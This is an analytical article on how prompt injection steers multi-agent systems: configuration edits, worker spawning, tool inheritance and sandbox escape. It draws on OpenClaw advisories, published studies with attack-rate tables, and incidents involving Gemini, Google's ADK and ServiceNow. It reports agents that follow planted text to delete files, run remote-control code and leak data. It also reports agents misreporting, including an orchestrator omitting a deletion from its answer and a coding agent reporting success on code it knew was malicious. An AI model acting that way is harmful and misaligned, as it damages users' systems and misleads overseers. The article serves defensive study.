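MITRE's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.4.20* (2026) lists the settings that the guard failed to protect, including the sandbox policy, active plugins, connections to outside tool servers and file system protections. A model that followed planted text could change and save these settings if it had access to the gateway tool, which OpenClaw reserves for the owner's sessions. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) therefore distinguishes the flaw from one that lets a stranger take over the gateway directly, though an owner's session is a natural target for indirect injection.

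OpenClaw's first fix added more settings to the guard's list of forbidden changes, but the list was still incomplete. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) explains that the developers maintained the list by hand and it had not kept up as the configuration grew. The model could still change settings that affected command execution, the forwarding of credentials and the operator's own policies, and the changes survived a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list with one of permitted changes, which covers only a few settings for prompts, models and when the agent responds to mentions. The guard now rejects any other change before the request reaches the gateway.

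If a developer adds a setting and forgets to update a list of forbidden changes, the model can alter the new setting. With a list of permitted changes, the same mistake stops the model from altering the setting, which is at worst an inconvenience. OpenClaw's developers rated the second flaw as high severity, even though it required the owner's tool, because their security model treats the AI model as untrusted no matter whose session it runs in.

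Guarding one route to an agent's settings doesn't protect them if another is left unguarded. NixOS lists a later OpenClaw flaw, present before version 2026.5.18, in which client programs with limited rights could send privileged commands through a chat route to change the configuration, including its list of permitted items. An attacker could exploit this flaw without prompt injection and change some of the same settings.

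### Blocking writes to configuration files

In January 2026 guidance, NVIDIA's AI Red Team lists blocking writes to configuration files as mandatory, both inside and outside the project folder. The rule covers any agent's configuration, so it stops an agent from changing another agent's configuration as well as its own. In the example of three agents in one folder, it covers all nine pairings of an agent with a configuration.

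NVIDIA's team counts permission settings as configuration, along with scripts that the harness runs on certain events, definitions of outside tool servers, and packaged skills that may contain code. The harness often runs some of these scripts, servers and skills outside the sandbox, so an agent that edits them from inside can get its commands run outside. In a shared repository, an altered script can reach everyone who downloads the project. The team also includes the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session. Editing these files changes no permissions, but it gives an attacker lasting influence over what the agent does.

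NVIDIA's team wants the operating system to enforce limits on editing settings files, because an agent with a shell could otherwise edit them with a command. The limits must also prevent the agent from creating a settings file where none exists, because the harness would load the new file too.

Deciding which files to include is harder. A list of known configuration files has the same weakness as OpenClaw's first guard, because any new agent or feature can add a file that isn't on the list. Rehberger suggests that agents should at least ask before writing to any file or folder whose name starts with a dot, which he considers the most practical approach for now. This would cover many future agents, provided they follow the naming custom. But it would miss common instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which doesn't start with a dot, and it would interrupt the user over some harmless files.

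Vendors can also let administrators store important settings where a project's files can't override them. Kaplan points out that Claude Code and Codex both support system-level managed settings of this kind. Administrators can use them to forbid the mode that skips approvals or to limit the available sandbox modes. This shrinks G(*b*), so an attacker gains less by editing the project's settings file. But these limits were off by default in both products, and someone has to configure them correctly for each agent.

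None of these measures covers ordinary project files that other programs run. An agent that can't change any settings could still add an attacker's command to a build script. When the developer later runs the script, the command runs with the developer's access, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed.

### When the user wants the agent to edit configuration

People often ask coding agents to edit configuration, for example to connect a new tool server, permit a test command or update the project's instructions. Kaplan acknowledges that a complete ban on such edits is the more durable protection but may prevent an agent from making legitimate changes. Users may also turn off a ban that gets in the way too often.

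One answer is for the harness to let the agent write code freely but stop any edit to a configuration file and ask the user to confirm it. VS Code has worked this way since September 2025. Kaplan regards a sandbox with approval prompts as a good compromise, because the decision to ask doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

NVIDIA's team wants no approval button for edits to an agent's own configuration files, and accepts only changes that the user makes by hand. Its warning about habituation supports this position. A user who has approved forty harmless edits may approve one that turns off all later approval prompts, particularly if the request shows the file name but not the line that will change.

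The two positions are closer than they look. Under NVIDIA's rule, the agent can still draft the change and explain it, and the user can copy it into the file. This takes perhaps a minute, which is little work for a sandbox policy or a tool server that someone sets up once. Teams may revise instruction files every week, so for those files it is more realistic to require a prompt that shows the exact change. OpenClaw adds an exception for a short list of settings that the agent may change by itself, because those changes can do little harm.

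Requiring a person to confirm permission changes works only if auto-approve can't skip the confirmation. Otherwise, an agent in an auto-approved session can rewrite its permissions without anyone seeing the request. If nobody is there to confirm a change, the harness should either refuse it or hold it until someone returns.

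## How injected text steers which workers are created and which tools they get

An orchestrator can bring in a dangerous tool without anyone editing a settings file, either by creating a worker that has the tool or by calling an existing agent that does. The model makes most of the decisions involved, using the files, web pages and reports in its context, and text planted there can influence each decision.

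### The orchestrator's decisions

Suppose again that a user asks an orchestrator to set up a downloaded repository, and that it can create readers and builders.

The orchestrator divides the task into steps based largely on the project's own instructions, so a stranger who wrote some of them can add a step that looks like part of the installation. The orchestrator may assign a separate worker to check the result, but this doesn't help if that worker follows the same text. In one run in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, a user wanted programming advice from a page that also contained an instruction to delete a file. The worker that fetched the page deleted the file. A second worker, assigned to verify the answer, fetched the page again and ran the same deletion. The experimenters had set only one of the four available workers to pursue the planted goal, so at least one of these two followed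 the page without being set to do so. The orchestrator left both workers in their roles and didn't mention the deletion in its final answer.

**Deciding whether to delegate.** An orchestrator has good reason to delegate when a job is large or needs a tool the orchestrator lacks. Injected text can give it a false reason, such as a claim that it can't open a file normally. This wouldn't work in Codex unless the user had already asked for workers.

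To choose a worker type, the model compares the job with the descriptions of the available types. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same investment assistant in two agent frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The assistant had no strict rules for delegation, and its orchestrator usually forwarded a request to whichever agent the request named. The attacker in those tests was the user, but text in a file can exploit the same behavior. The text doesn't have to name a type. For example, if it says that the project needs compiling, the builder is the only type that fits.

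In some designs, the model also lists the worker's tools in the spawn call, so it has to guess what the job will require. Because a worker with too few tools will fail and one with extra tools will usually succeed, the model has a reason to list more than the job needs, even without an attacker. A planted claim that an installation needs a shell and network access is hard to dismiss because it may well be true.

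The orchestrator writes a worker's task from what it has read, so it may copy a command, file name or web address from injected text into the task. An ordinary worker that lacks the user's original request has little to compare the task with.

The user's request determines how many of these decisions the attacker must influence. Setting up the repository requires a builder anyway, so the attacker only has to affect the task text. If the user had asked for a summary of the project, the planted text would also have to make the orchestrator create a builder for a job that a reader could do. A user or a harness could detect that mismatch in the spawn call much more easily than an extra command in an installation task.

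The orchestrator may also make these decisions again after each worker's report, which can repeat planted text.

### Why the request can look harmless

A model that would refuse to run a malicious program may still create a builder, because creating builders is part of its job. The spawn call might only tell the builder to follow the project's installation instructions, while the harmful command is in a file that the builder will open later. In that case, neither the model nor a user asked to confirm the call would see anything suspicious in it.

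Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, add an explanation based on what agents report to each other. They distinguish data, such as the contents of a web page, from metadata, such as progress reports and error messages. An orchestrator is useful partly because it responds to metadata. If one agent reports that it couldn't read a file, the orchestrator tries another agent or method.

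In the attack, the user asks the system to read a file containing a false error message, which implies that an agent has to run the file to see its contents. The file-reading agent passes the message on as if its own attempt had failed. The orchestrator then asks the one agent that can run code to deal with the problem. This request looks like an ordinary attempt to finish the user's task, but it gives that agent the attacker's program. Triedman and colleagues compare the file-reading agent to Hardy's confused deputy, because the attacker's request now appears to come from a trusted part of the system.

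### Attack rates in three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT with near-default settings. They ran AutoGen in three ways. In Magentic-One and Selector, an orchestrator chooses which agent acts next. In the third, the agents take turns in a fixed order. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI.

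In the main experiment, the user asked the system to look at a web page. Text on the page led the system to download and run a program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers tested each combination of system and model 60 times, with ten runs for each pairing of two wordings of the user's request and three styles of false error message. They altered the agent that runs code so that it recorded the attack instead of carrying it out. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

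| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as average success rates of 45% to 64%, but it seems to have swapped AutoGen's web-page and local-file averages. The three AutoGen rows average 67%, 70% and 77%, which are the figures the paper gives for local files. The rates for individual models are therefore safer to rely on than the summary range.

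The researchers also asked the systems directly to run malicious code. Systems using GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran it, and those using GPT-4o-mini ran it in 6% of cases. The harmless appearance of the request therefore mattered for these two models. It explains less about the Gemini models, which never refused the direct request and ran the code in about 40% of cases.

Three older injection templates succeeded at most 1% of the time. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is a new kind, distinct from indirect prompt injection. Under a broad definition, it is still indirect prompt injection, because the system follows instructions that an attacker placed in a web page. But the comparison shows that a system can resist familiar injected commands and still follow a false error message.

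When the agents ran in a fixed order, no orchestrator chose the next agent, yet the attack worked at least as well as it did with Selector for three of the four models. The agent that runs code still gets its turn, and it can see part of what the other agents have said and done. Taking away the model's choice of agent therefore doesn't help if the agent with the dangerous tool still reads the planted text.

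Refusal by one agent didn't reliably stop the others. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a warning not to run it. A third agent then ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and wrote warnings into the code. However, it reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code.

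All the agents in these experiments existed from the start, with their tools assigned. The rates therefore measure how often planted text can activate a stronger agent, and don't cover orchestrators that create workers or choose their tools. The models are also old, and no person had to approve the final command.

### Attack rates by route

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) distinguish the routes by which text can reach and steer a multi-agent system. They tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents: an orchestrator and one agent each for document retrieval, code execution, analysis, compliance checking and output writing. Each agent was instructed to reject unauthorised requests. An attack succeeded if the target agent acted outside its permitted scope, so successes could include leaking data or skipping a compliance check as well as using a stronger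 tool.

The researchers tried 50 injected texts on each of 14 routes. When a text failed in early rounds, they revised it to get past the agents' instructions. They ran every route on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported only the highest of the three rates.

| Group | Routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% |
| Output and descriptions of tools | 4 | 43% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% |
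| Manipulation of the orchestrator | 3 | 28% |

Three of the routes correspond closely to the orchestrator's decisions. Instructions hidden in a tool's description, which can redirect the choice of tool, succeeded in 42% of attempts. Attempts to make the orchestrator send a task to an unsuitable agent succeeded 32% of the time, and attempts to make an agent request subtasks from agents outside the intended path succeeded 26% of the time. The paper's table lists the orchestrator as a target on nine of the 14 routes.

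These figures give only a rough ranking. With 50 attempts, an observed rate of 32% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 46%, so the data can't establish that misdirecting a task is easier than requesting a subtask from the wrong agent. Each figure is also the highest result from three models, which biases it upwards. The system has a fixed group of six agents, so an attacker could misdirect work but couldn't create a new worker. The rates were measured before the researchers added their proposed architectural defences.

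### Free tool lists, fixed types and existing agents

A developer can let an orchestrator get help in three main ways. The orchestrator can write a list of tools for each new worker, choose from worker types the developer has defined, or call an existing agent.

| | Free tool list | Fixed worker types | Existing agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses | Each tool and the task text | The type and the task text | The agent and the message |
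| Planted text can bring in | Any combination of tools the harness permits | Any combination a developer has defined | The tools and account of any agent the orchestrator can call |
| A developer can check in advance | The largest permitted list | Every definition | Every running agent and its permissions |

In a free-list design with *n* available tools, the model can request 2ⁿ combinations. Four tools give 16 combinations, and 20 give more than a million. Developers can't review that many, so they have to decide which tools and combinations the harness will refuse. With two fixed types, they have only two tool sets to review. Fixed types also prevent the model from assembling a combination that no developer considered, such as access to both private files and the network.

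For ordinary work, though, a free list can be the more careful design. If the orchestrator needs a worker only to correct a spelling mistake, it can list just read and write. With fixed types, it would have to use a builder, which also has a shell and network access. A developer can add narrower types, but has to predict which ones people will need. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) says that narrowing agents' tool access reduces the damage one injection can do, but makes the agents less flexible and autonomous and adds overhead. It also notes that narrow access doesn't prevent harmful use of the tools that remain.

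Besides tools, an existing agent may have its own account, credentials and data from earlier work, and other systems may trust its messages. An orchestrator that can call the agent may be able to use all of this, even if the developer only meant the orchestrator to get help with a single task.

In all three designs, Auth(*a*) includes any shell that the orchestrator can obtain in this way. The designs differ in how easily a developer can find that shell and restrict access to it. Triedman and colleagues, like Paul and Nandy, tested only existing agents, so their results can't show which design is safest.

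### Google's Gemini assistants

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that a meeting invitation could lead Google's Gemini assistant to operate devices in the user's home. The assistant had an orchestrator and separate agents for services such as Calendar, Gmail and Google Home. To keep one agent from misusing another, Google let only the orchestrator start agents and kept each agent's context private except for its output.

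The researchers used that output for an attack by placing instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked about upcoming events, the Calendar agent returned the title and the orchestrator read it. Later, when the user thanked the assistant, the orchestrator called the Google Home agent, which opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. The Calendar agent had no access to these devices and never called the Home agent itself. The attack didn't break the rule about who could start agents, because the planted text influenced the orchestrator, which was allowed to start them.

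The researchers carried out the attacks on Google's live products using their own accounts and recorded them on video, but they don't give a success rate. The windows opened only after the user's next message, which seemed unrelated, so the cause was also harder to recognise.

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025. In a reply printed in the paper, Google called the techniques theoretical but said it had sped up its work on them. Google introduced more user confirmations for sensitive actions, including controlling devices and acting across applications. It also improved its handling of suspicious links and added classifiers to detect injected instructions. Google said it had rerun the original attacks and many variations in internal tests. The confirmations address this case most directly because they apply when the Home agent is about to act, no matter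 what led the orchestrator to call it.

### Google's ADK repository

In 2026 the security company Pillar Security found a similar weakness in the public GitHub repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes two pairs of agents. In each pair, an agent that anyone could reach was able to start one reserved for trusted people.

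In the first pair, a triage agent read code changes proposed by the public and could look them up, label them and comment on them. A second agent, based on Gemini, started when a trusted person addressed it in a comment. The system checked that the commenter had the necessary rights in the repository. But Google's team had connected the triage agent to an ordinary user account with a collaborator's rights, so the triage agent's comments passed the check. An attacker could plant text in a proposed change to get the triage agent to post a comment that started the second agent and gave it a task.

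Posting comments was part of the triage agent's normal job, so a list of its tools would not have looked alarming. The second agent had a shell because its settings didn't restrict the built-in tools. It also had a credential that could edit other people's comments and submit reviews but couldn't add code to the repository. Lisichkin showed how an attacker might use the credential to fake a record of a maintainer requesting a review and the agent approving the change. A person would still have had to accept the change.

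Lisichkin tested this attack in a copy of the setup, using his own accounts. Pillar calls it the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production environment. That claim is doubtful because Nassi and colleagues had reported their attacks on live Gemini products more than a year earlier.

Over the weekend after Lisichkin's initial discovery, Google's team added another pair of agents. One analysed issues submitted by the public, and the other wrote code to fix an issue after a trusted person requested it in a comment. The analysing agent used the same privileged account, so it could make the request itself. A filter limited the second agent's shell to two programs, but one of them could start other programs, so an attacker could have read the account's credential and a key for Google's cloud service. Lisichkin couldn't tell from outside whether the credential allowed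 someone to add code directly.

Lisichkin reported the two pairs to Google separately in early June. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because the attack depended on deceiving a maintainer, but credited the finding and made the repository more secure. For the second, Lisichkin confirmed on 2 July that the affected workflows were gone, and Google reported a fix on 21 July. Google argued that the possible impact was smaller because outside code goes through an additional internal review before entering its own codebase. It confirmed that the exposed key gave access to Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a separate project used for managing GitHub.

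### ServiceNow's Now Assist

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets and other records. Its Now Assist agents can find and call one another even if nobody has placed them in the same workflow. AppOmni, a security company, found that text planted in a ticket could exploit this feature (The Hacker News, November 2025).

In ServiceNow, agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team by default and are visible to a component called the Orchestrator. When an agent can't complete a job, the Orchestrator searches the team for one that can. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which agents a company has.

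AppOmni's researcher used two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read and categorised tickets, and the other could also create and change records. From an account with few rights, he submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. When an administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, the system brought in the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own. The agents could read the confidential ticket, which the attacker couldn't open, because they ran with the administrator's rights. In other tests, the researcher got agents to give a user the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

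ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. ServiceNow had some grounds for this, because companies can put agents in separate teams and require a person to supervise each use of a powerful tool. AppOmni says the attacks work only when tools run without supervision. But the agents were grouped together and visible by default, and AppOmni found that many administrators didn't know about the component that connects them. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but its account gives enough detail for customers to check their settings.

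### Whether better models solve the problem

Newer models resist prompt injection much better than those in the experiments. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model's safety tests, which includes a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. In that benchmark, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases when allowed 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark in 16.5% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%.

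Results in web browsers improved even more. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the problem might be over in browsers. The article also cites OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

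A low rate per attempt can still be dangerous because attackers can try again. They can edit a file, submit another ticket or send a new invitation. If each attempt has probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table compares this formula with published results. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to compare the models.

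| Model and setting | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

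The reported rates rise with repetition, but more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks succeed half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average, but even 100 attempts will succeed in only 10% of the scenarios. Repetition helps the attacker most in scenarios that have a weakness, and a low average rate can hide those scenarios.

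An attacker can also try many targets at once. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each has a 0.2% chance of following it, an average of 20 will follow it, whether or not the outcomes are independent. An orchestrator that sends several workers to the same page gives the attacker several attempts in one session. Revising the text can also help. In the ADK case, the triage agent ignored Lisichkin's early attempts, but he succeeded after adapting his text to the repository's rules for contributors.

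The benchmarks may overstate some risks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, developed with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Participants could see the conversation before they wrote their attack, and they knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers often know less, and the organisers call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn. They make no claim about how often attacks happen. The scenarios cover agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen, but none of these categories tests the decision to create a worker separately, so a model could do well on all of them and still react badly to a false error report from another agent.

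Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attackers often succeeded when the model operated a screen. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, which could no longer show much improvement, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. But in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack.

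A more capable orchestrator can be better at carrying out an attack once it has accepted the false premise. In Triedman and colleagues' tests of data theft with CrewAI, planted text in a local file succeeded in 37% or 65% of runs when GPT-4o was the orchestrator, depending on which model the workers used. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini as orchestrator, the rates were 23% and 42%. The researchers suggest that stronger orchestrators complete long sequences of steps more reliably. Today's best models are not necessarily less safe, because their resistance to injection has improved too.

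Many systems won't use the most resistant models throughout. A developer may choose a cheap model for readers because they only have to search and summarise. Resistance varies widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's later tracker, in which 15 attacks were enough to compromise Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 2.3% of cases, but Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. In the repository example, a reader running on a less resistant model could follow the stranger's text and return a misleading report, and the more resistant orchestrator would then have to decide whether a builder should act on it.

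## What a new worker inherits from its parent

A worker can have a dangerous tool even though nobody asked for one. A spawn call often contains little more than a task, so the harness has to fill in the other settings. If the call doesn't mention tools, the harness may copy the parent's, supply a standard set, or use the settings of another agent named in the call.

Suppose an orchestrator with shell access creates a worker to summarise a web page. The worker only needs to read the page, but the call that creates it lists no tools, so the harness copies the orchestrator's set. The worker then opens an untrusted page while it has shell access. An attacker who planted text on that page doesn't have to influence which tools the worker gets, because the harness has already supplied them.

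### What can pass to a child

Besides its tools, a child worker needs settings for its sandbox, credentials, memory and right to create its own workers. The table shows the defaults for these settings in OpenClaw, the agent with the incomplete configuration guard, as documented in May 2026.

| | Default in OpenClaw, May 2026 | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Everything the parent's or the named agent's settings allow, except tools for managing sessions and the system | A worker with a small job has a shell |
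| Sandbox | Same as the parent; the harness refuses to create an unsandboxed child for a sandboxed parent | If the check fails, the child's commands reach the whole computer |
| Credentials | Those of the child's own agent, with the main agent's as a fallback | The child can log in to services its job doesn't involve |
| Memory | A blank conversation and some standing instruction files, or a copy of the parent's conversation if the child belongs to a chat thread | Secrets or planted text pass to the child |
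| Further workers | None for the child; up to five active children for the main agent | If the limit fails, workers can multiply |

Tools and credentials are powers, and they shouldn't grow on the way down. Sandboxes and limits are restrictions, and they shouldn't disappear. If P(*a*) is the parent's set of powers and R(*a*) its set of restrictions, a child *b* should satisfy

P(*b*) ⊆ P(*a*) and R(*a*) ⊆ R(*b*).

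Developers are much more likely to notice when a child agent lacks a tool it needs than when it lacks a restriction, because the missing tool makes the job fail. A child agent without its parent's sandbox still completes the job, so tests of ordinary jobs will rarely reveal that the sandbox is missing.

Neither rule fits memory well. Giving a child the whole conversation may also give it planted text, but without the conversation it has less information about what the user wanted. A child may also inherit an auto-approve setting, which adds no tools but lets the child use the ones it has without confirmation.

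Credentials are the hardest of the five to narrow in OpenClaw. The harness adds the shared credentials to the child's own. An operator can give the child's agent a separate account for a service, which takes precedence, but the other shared accounts remain available. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, in a version from October 2026, states that no setting isolates an agent from the shared accounts.

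### Children outside the sandbox

OpenClaw can run several agents with separate configurations, and if the operator allows it, a spawn call can name which one the child runs under. GCVE's *GHSA-P7GR-F84W-HQG5* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how this let a sandboxed session create a child that ran without a sandbox. The session only had to name an agent whose own sandbox was off.

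The flaw, CVE-2026-32048, affected only setups that mixed sandboxed and unsandboxed agents and let one agent create children under another. Version 2026.3.1 added a check to the spawn call. The harness now rejects the call if the parent is inside a sandbox and the child would run outside one.

A day after publishing that flaw, the developers disclosed another, GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3. OpenClaw can also start outside coding agents, such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI, as children through a connection called ACP, which the orchestrator selects with a setting in the same spawn call. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25423 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026), the flaw arose because the harness enforced sandbox inheritance for ordinary children but had no equivalent check for ACP children.

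ACP children run directly on the host computer, so the harness can't put them in OpenClaw's sandbox. Version 2026.3.2 therefore blocks every request for an ACP child from a sandboxed session. It also blocks any call that asks for an ACP child and requires a sandbox. The developers also changed the guidance that sandboxed models receive so that it no longer lists ACP children as an option.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026), a chat command could still start ACP sessions without the check that the developers had added to the spawn tool. OSV's *CVE-2026-27646* (2026) lists the flaw in versions before 2026.3.7. People normally type such commands themselves, so this flaw is less obviously exploitable through prompt injection than the two in the spawn tool.

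### Too much control and too few limits

A child can also inherit its parent's control over other workers. OSV's *GHSA-4w7m-58cg-cmff* (2026) describes a flaw in workers at the bottom of the tree, which have no children to manage. These workers still had the tool for steering and stopping other workers, and the harness checked their requests against the parent's rights. A sandboxed worker with few tools could therefore steer a sibling with more, which would carry out the instructions with its own tools. The harness only blocked a worker from targeting itself.

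Version 2026.3.11 removes the control tool from such workers by default. It also lets each agent steer or stop only its own descendants, so a request aimed at a sibling fails even if the worker has the tool.

GCVE's *GHSA-Q3JJ-46PQ-826R* (2026) reports that in CVE-2026-44997, the harness could fail to pass on a restricted worker's limits when that worker created an ACP child. These limits covered the depth of the tree, the number of children, the workers it could control and the agents it could target. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.4.21.

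A depth limit works only if the harness tracks each worker's depth. Suppose the limit is two layers and a worker in the first layer creates a child. The harness has to record that the child is in the second layer and isn't allowed to create another worker. Otherwise, it may treat the child as the start of a new tree, and do the same with that child's children.

The sandbox check compares two states when the child is created, but the harness must store these other limits for later. In version 2026.4.22, it works out the child's limits and saves them with the child's session. It then enforces the maximum depth, the maximum number of active children, and the inherited limit on which workers the child can control.

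### Why the fault recurred

OpenClaw's developers understood the danger after the first flaw and added a sound check, but they had to apply it on every route to a new child. The spawn tool used one route for ordinary children and another for ACP children, and the chat command was a third. Each route needed the sandbox check and had to carry over the four limits on depth, number, control and targets. With three routes and five restrictions, there were fifteen places where an omission would be a flaw. If every route passed through one piece of code that applied all five restrictions, a new route would need no checks of its own.

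The order in which a harness adds and filters tools also matters. OSV's *CVE-2026-44998* (2026) describes a flaw that allowed restricted tools to be added to an agent's tool set after the harness had applied its filters, including those for workers. Even correct filters could therefore miss these tools.

The text that the harness adds to a child's prompt can also undo a restriction. In OSV's *CVE-2026-53826* (2026), a child created by a sandboxed parent could learn from this text where the workspace was really located on the host computer. The leak was minor and gave the child no new tool, but it exposed information that the sandbox was meant to hide. The developers fixed it in version 2026.4.26, after they had repaired the ACP limits.

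### What the severity scores measure

The published scores for these flaws vary widely, sometimes for the same flaw.

| Flaw | Fixed in version | Published severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32048, unsandboxed child under another agent | 2026.3.1 | Moderate; 7.7, high |
| GHSA-474h-prjg-mmw3, unsandboxed ACP child | 2026.3.2 | 8.0, high |
| CVE-2026-27646, ACP chat command | 2026.3.7 | 5.8, medium; 6.1, medium |
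| CVE-2026-32915, control of siblings | 2026.3.11 | 8.8, high; 9.3, critical |
| CVE-2026-44997, limits lost by ACP children | 2026.4.22 | 2.3, low; 5.3, medium |

The scores vary partly because they use different versions of the scoring system. For example, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-26500 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) gives the chat command 6.1 under version 3.1, while OSV gives it 5.8 under version 4. The two scores for control of siblings also come from different versions, and the higher one appears in OSV's *CVE-2026-32915* (2026).

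Assessors disagree about how easy CVE-2026-32048 is to exploit and how much harm it can do. The GitHub entry reproduced by GCVE rates the attack as easy, with no account required, but the harm as limited. The record from the security company VulnCheck, reproduced in OSV's *CVE-2026-32048* (2026), rates the attack as difficult and dependent on particular conditions, but the harm to the system's secrecy, integrity and availability as serious. Both views are reasonable, because an unsandboxed child may have a harmless set of tools or a shell on a computer full of private files.

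Two severity assessments of CVE-2026-44997 differ only on whether the attack needs special conditions in the target system. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41222 · Npm · Openclaw* (2026) reproduces an assessment in which no such conditions are needed, with a score of 5.3. The score is 2.3 in OSV's *CVE-2026-44997* (2026), which assumes they are.

None of these scores measures how often a model would follow planted text. The record for CVE-2026-32048 assumes the attacker has a sandboxed session. An attacker could take control of one through prompt injection, but someone the operator allows to chat with a sandboxed agent would already have one. An attacker who relies on injection has to get the model to follow the planted text and then make a spawn call that names a suitable agent or selects ACP. The advisories establish what the harness would have allowed after that call.

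### A limit based on the worker's role

The advisories concern children that escaped a restriction on their parents. Cai and colleagues considered what a worker should have access to in the first place. Under their rule, Access(*b*) ⊆ τ(ρ(*b*)), a worker *b* can use only what is in the set τ for its role ρ(*b*).

If the role "reader" comes with only a file-reading tool, then τ(reader) = {read}. A harness that also gives a reader a shell breaks the role rule, even if the reader's parent has a shell and the parent rule, P(*b*) ⊆ P(*a*), would permit it. A builder with a shell satisfies the role rule but breaks the parent rule if its parent has no shell. A harness needs both rules to prevent both mistakes, and the capability registry that Cai and colleagues propose combines them.

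OpenClaw did not assign tools to workers by role. By default, every worker received all tools except the four for listing, reading, messaging and creating sessions. The remaining tools could include the shell, file operations, web browsing and every installed plugin. Operators could set a narrower list.

The paper is less precise about what τ means. By its definition, τ(*r*) contains the resources *authorised* for role *r*, but its argument about OpenClaw uses the resources *necessary* for the role. If τ means authorised resources, OpenClaw's broad default arguably authorises nearly everything and breaks no rule. The default clearly breaks the rule if τ means necessary resources, but then someone has to decide what each role needs. Ji and colleagues' definition of privilege escalation raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which actions belong in the minimal set. This is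 easy for a worker that tells jokes, but one that sets up software may need a download nobody foresaw.

### The tests on OpenClaw

Cai and colleagues ran OpenClaw version 3.13 in an isolated container and messaged its agents through a Discord server. They kept most of the default settings but turned on shell access. The paper's introduction calls this a stock deployment, which is somewhat inaccurate because the shell was the most dangerous tool involved.

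To test inherited memory, the researchers gave the main agent a rule to read a certain file and report its contents whenever a message contained a particular word. The main agent then created a worker to tell jokes about history. The researchers changed the file and sent the worker a message containing the word. The worker read the file and reported the new contents, although nobody had given it the rule. The rule was harmless, but a planted instruction could pass to a worker in the same way.

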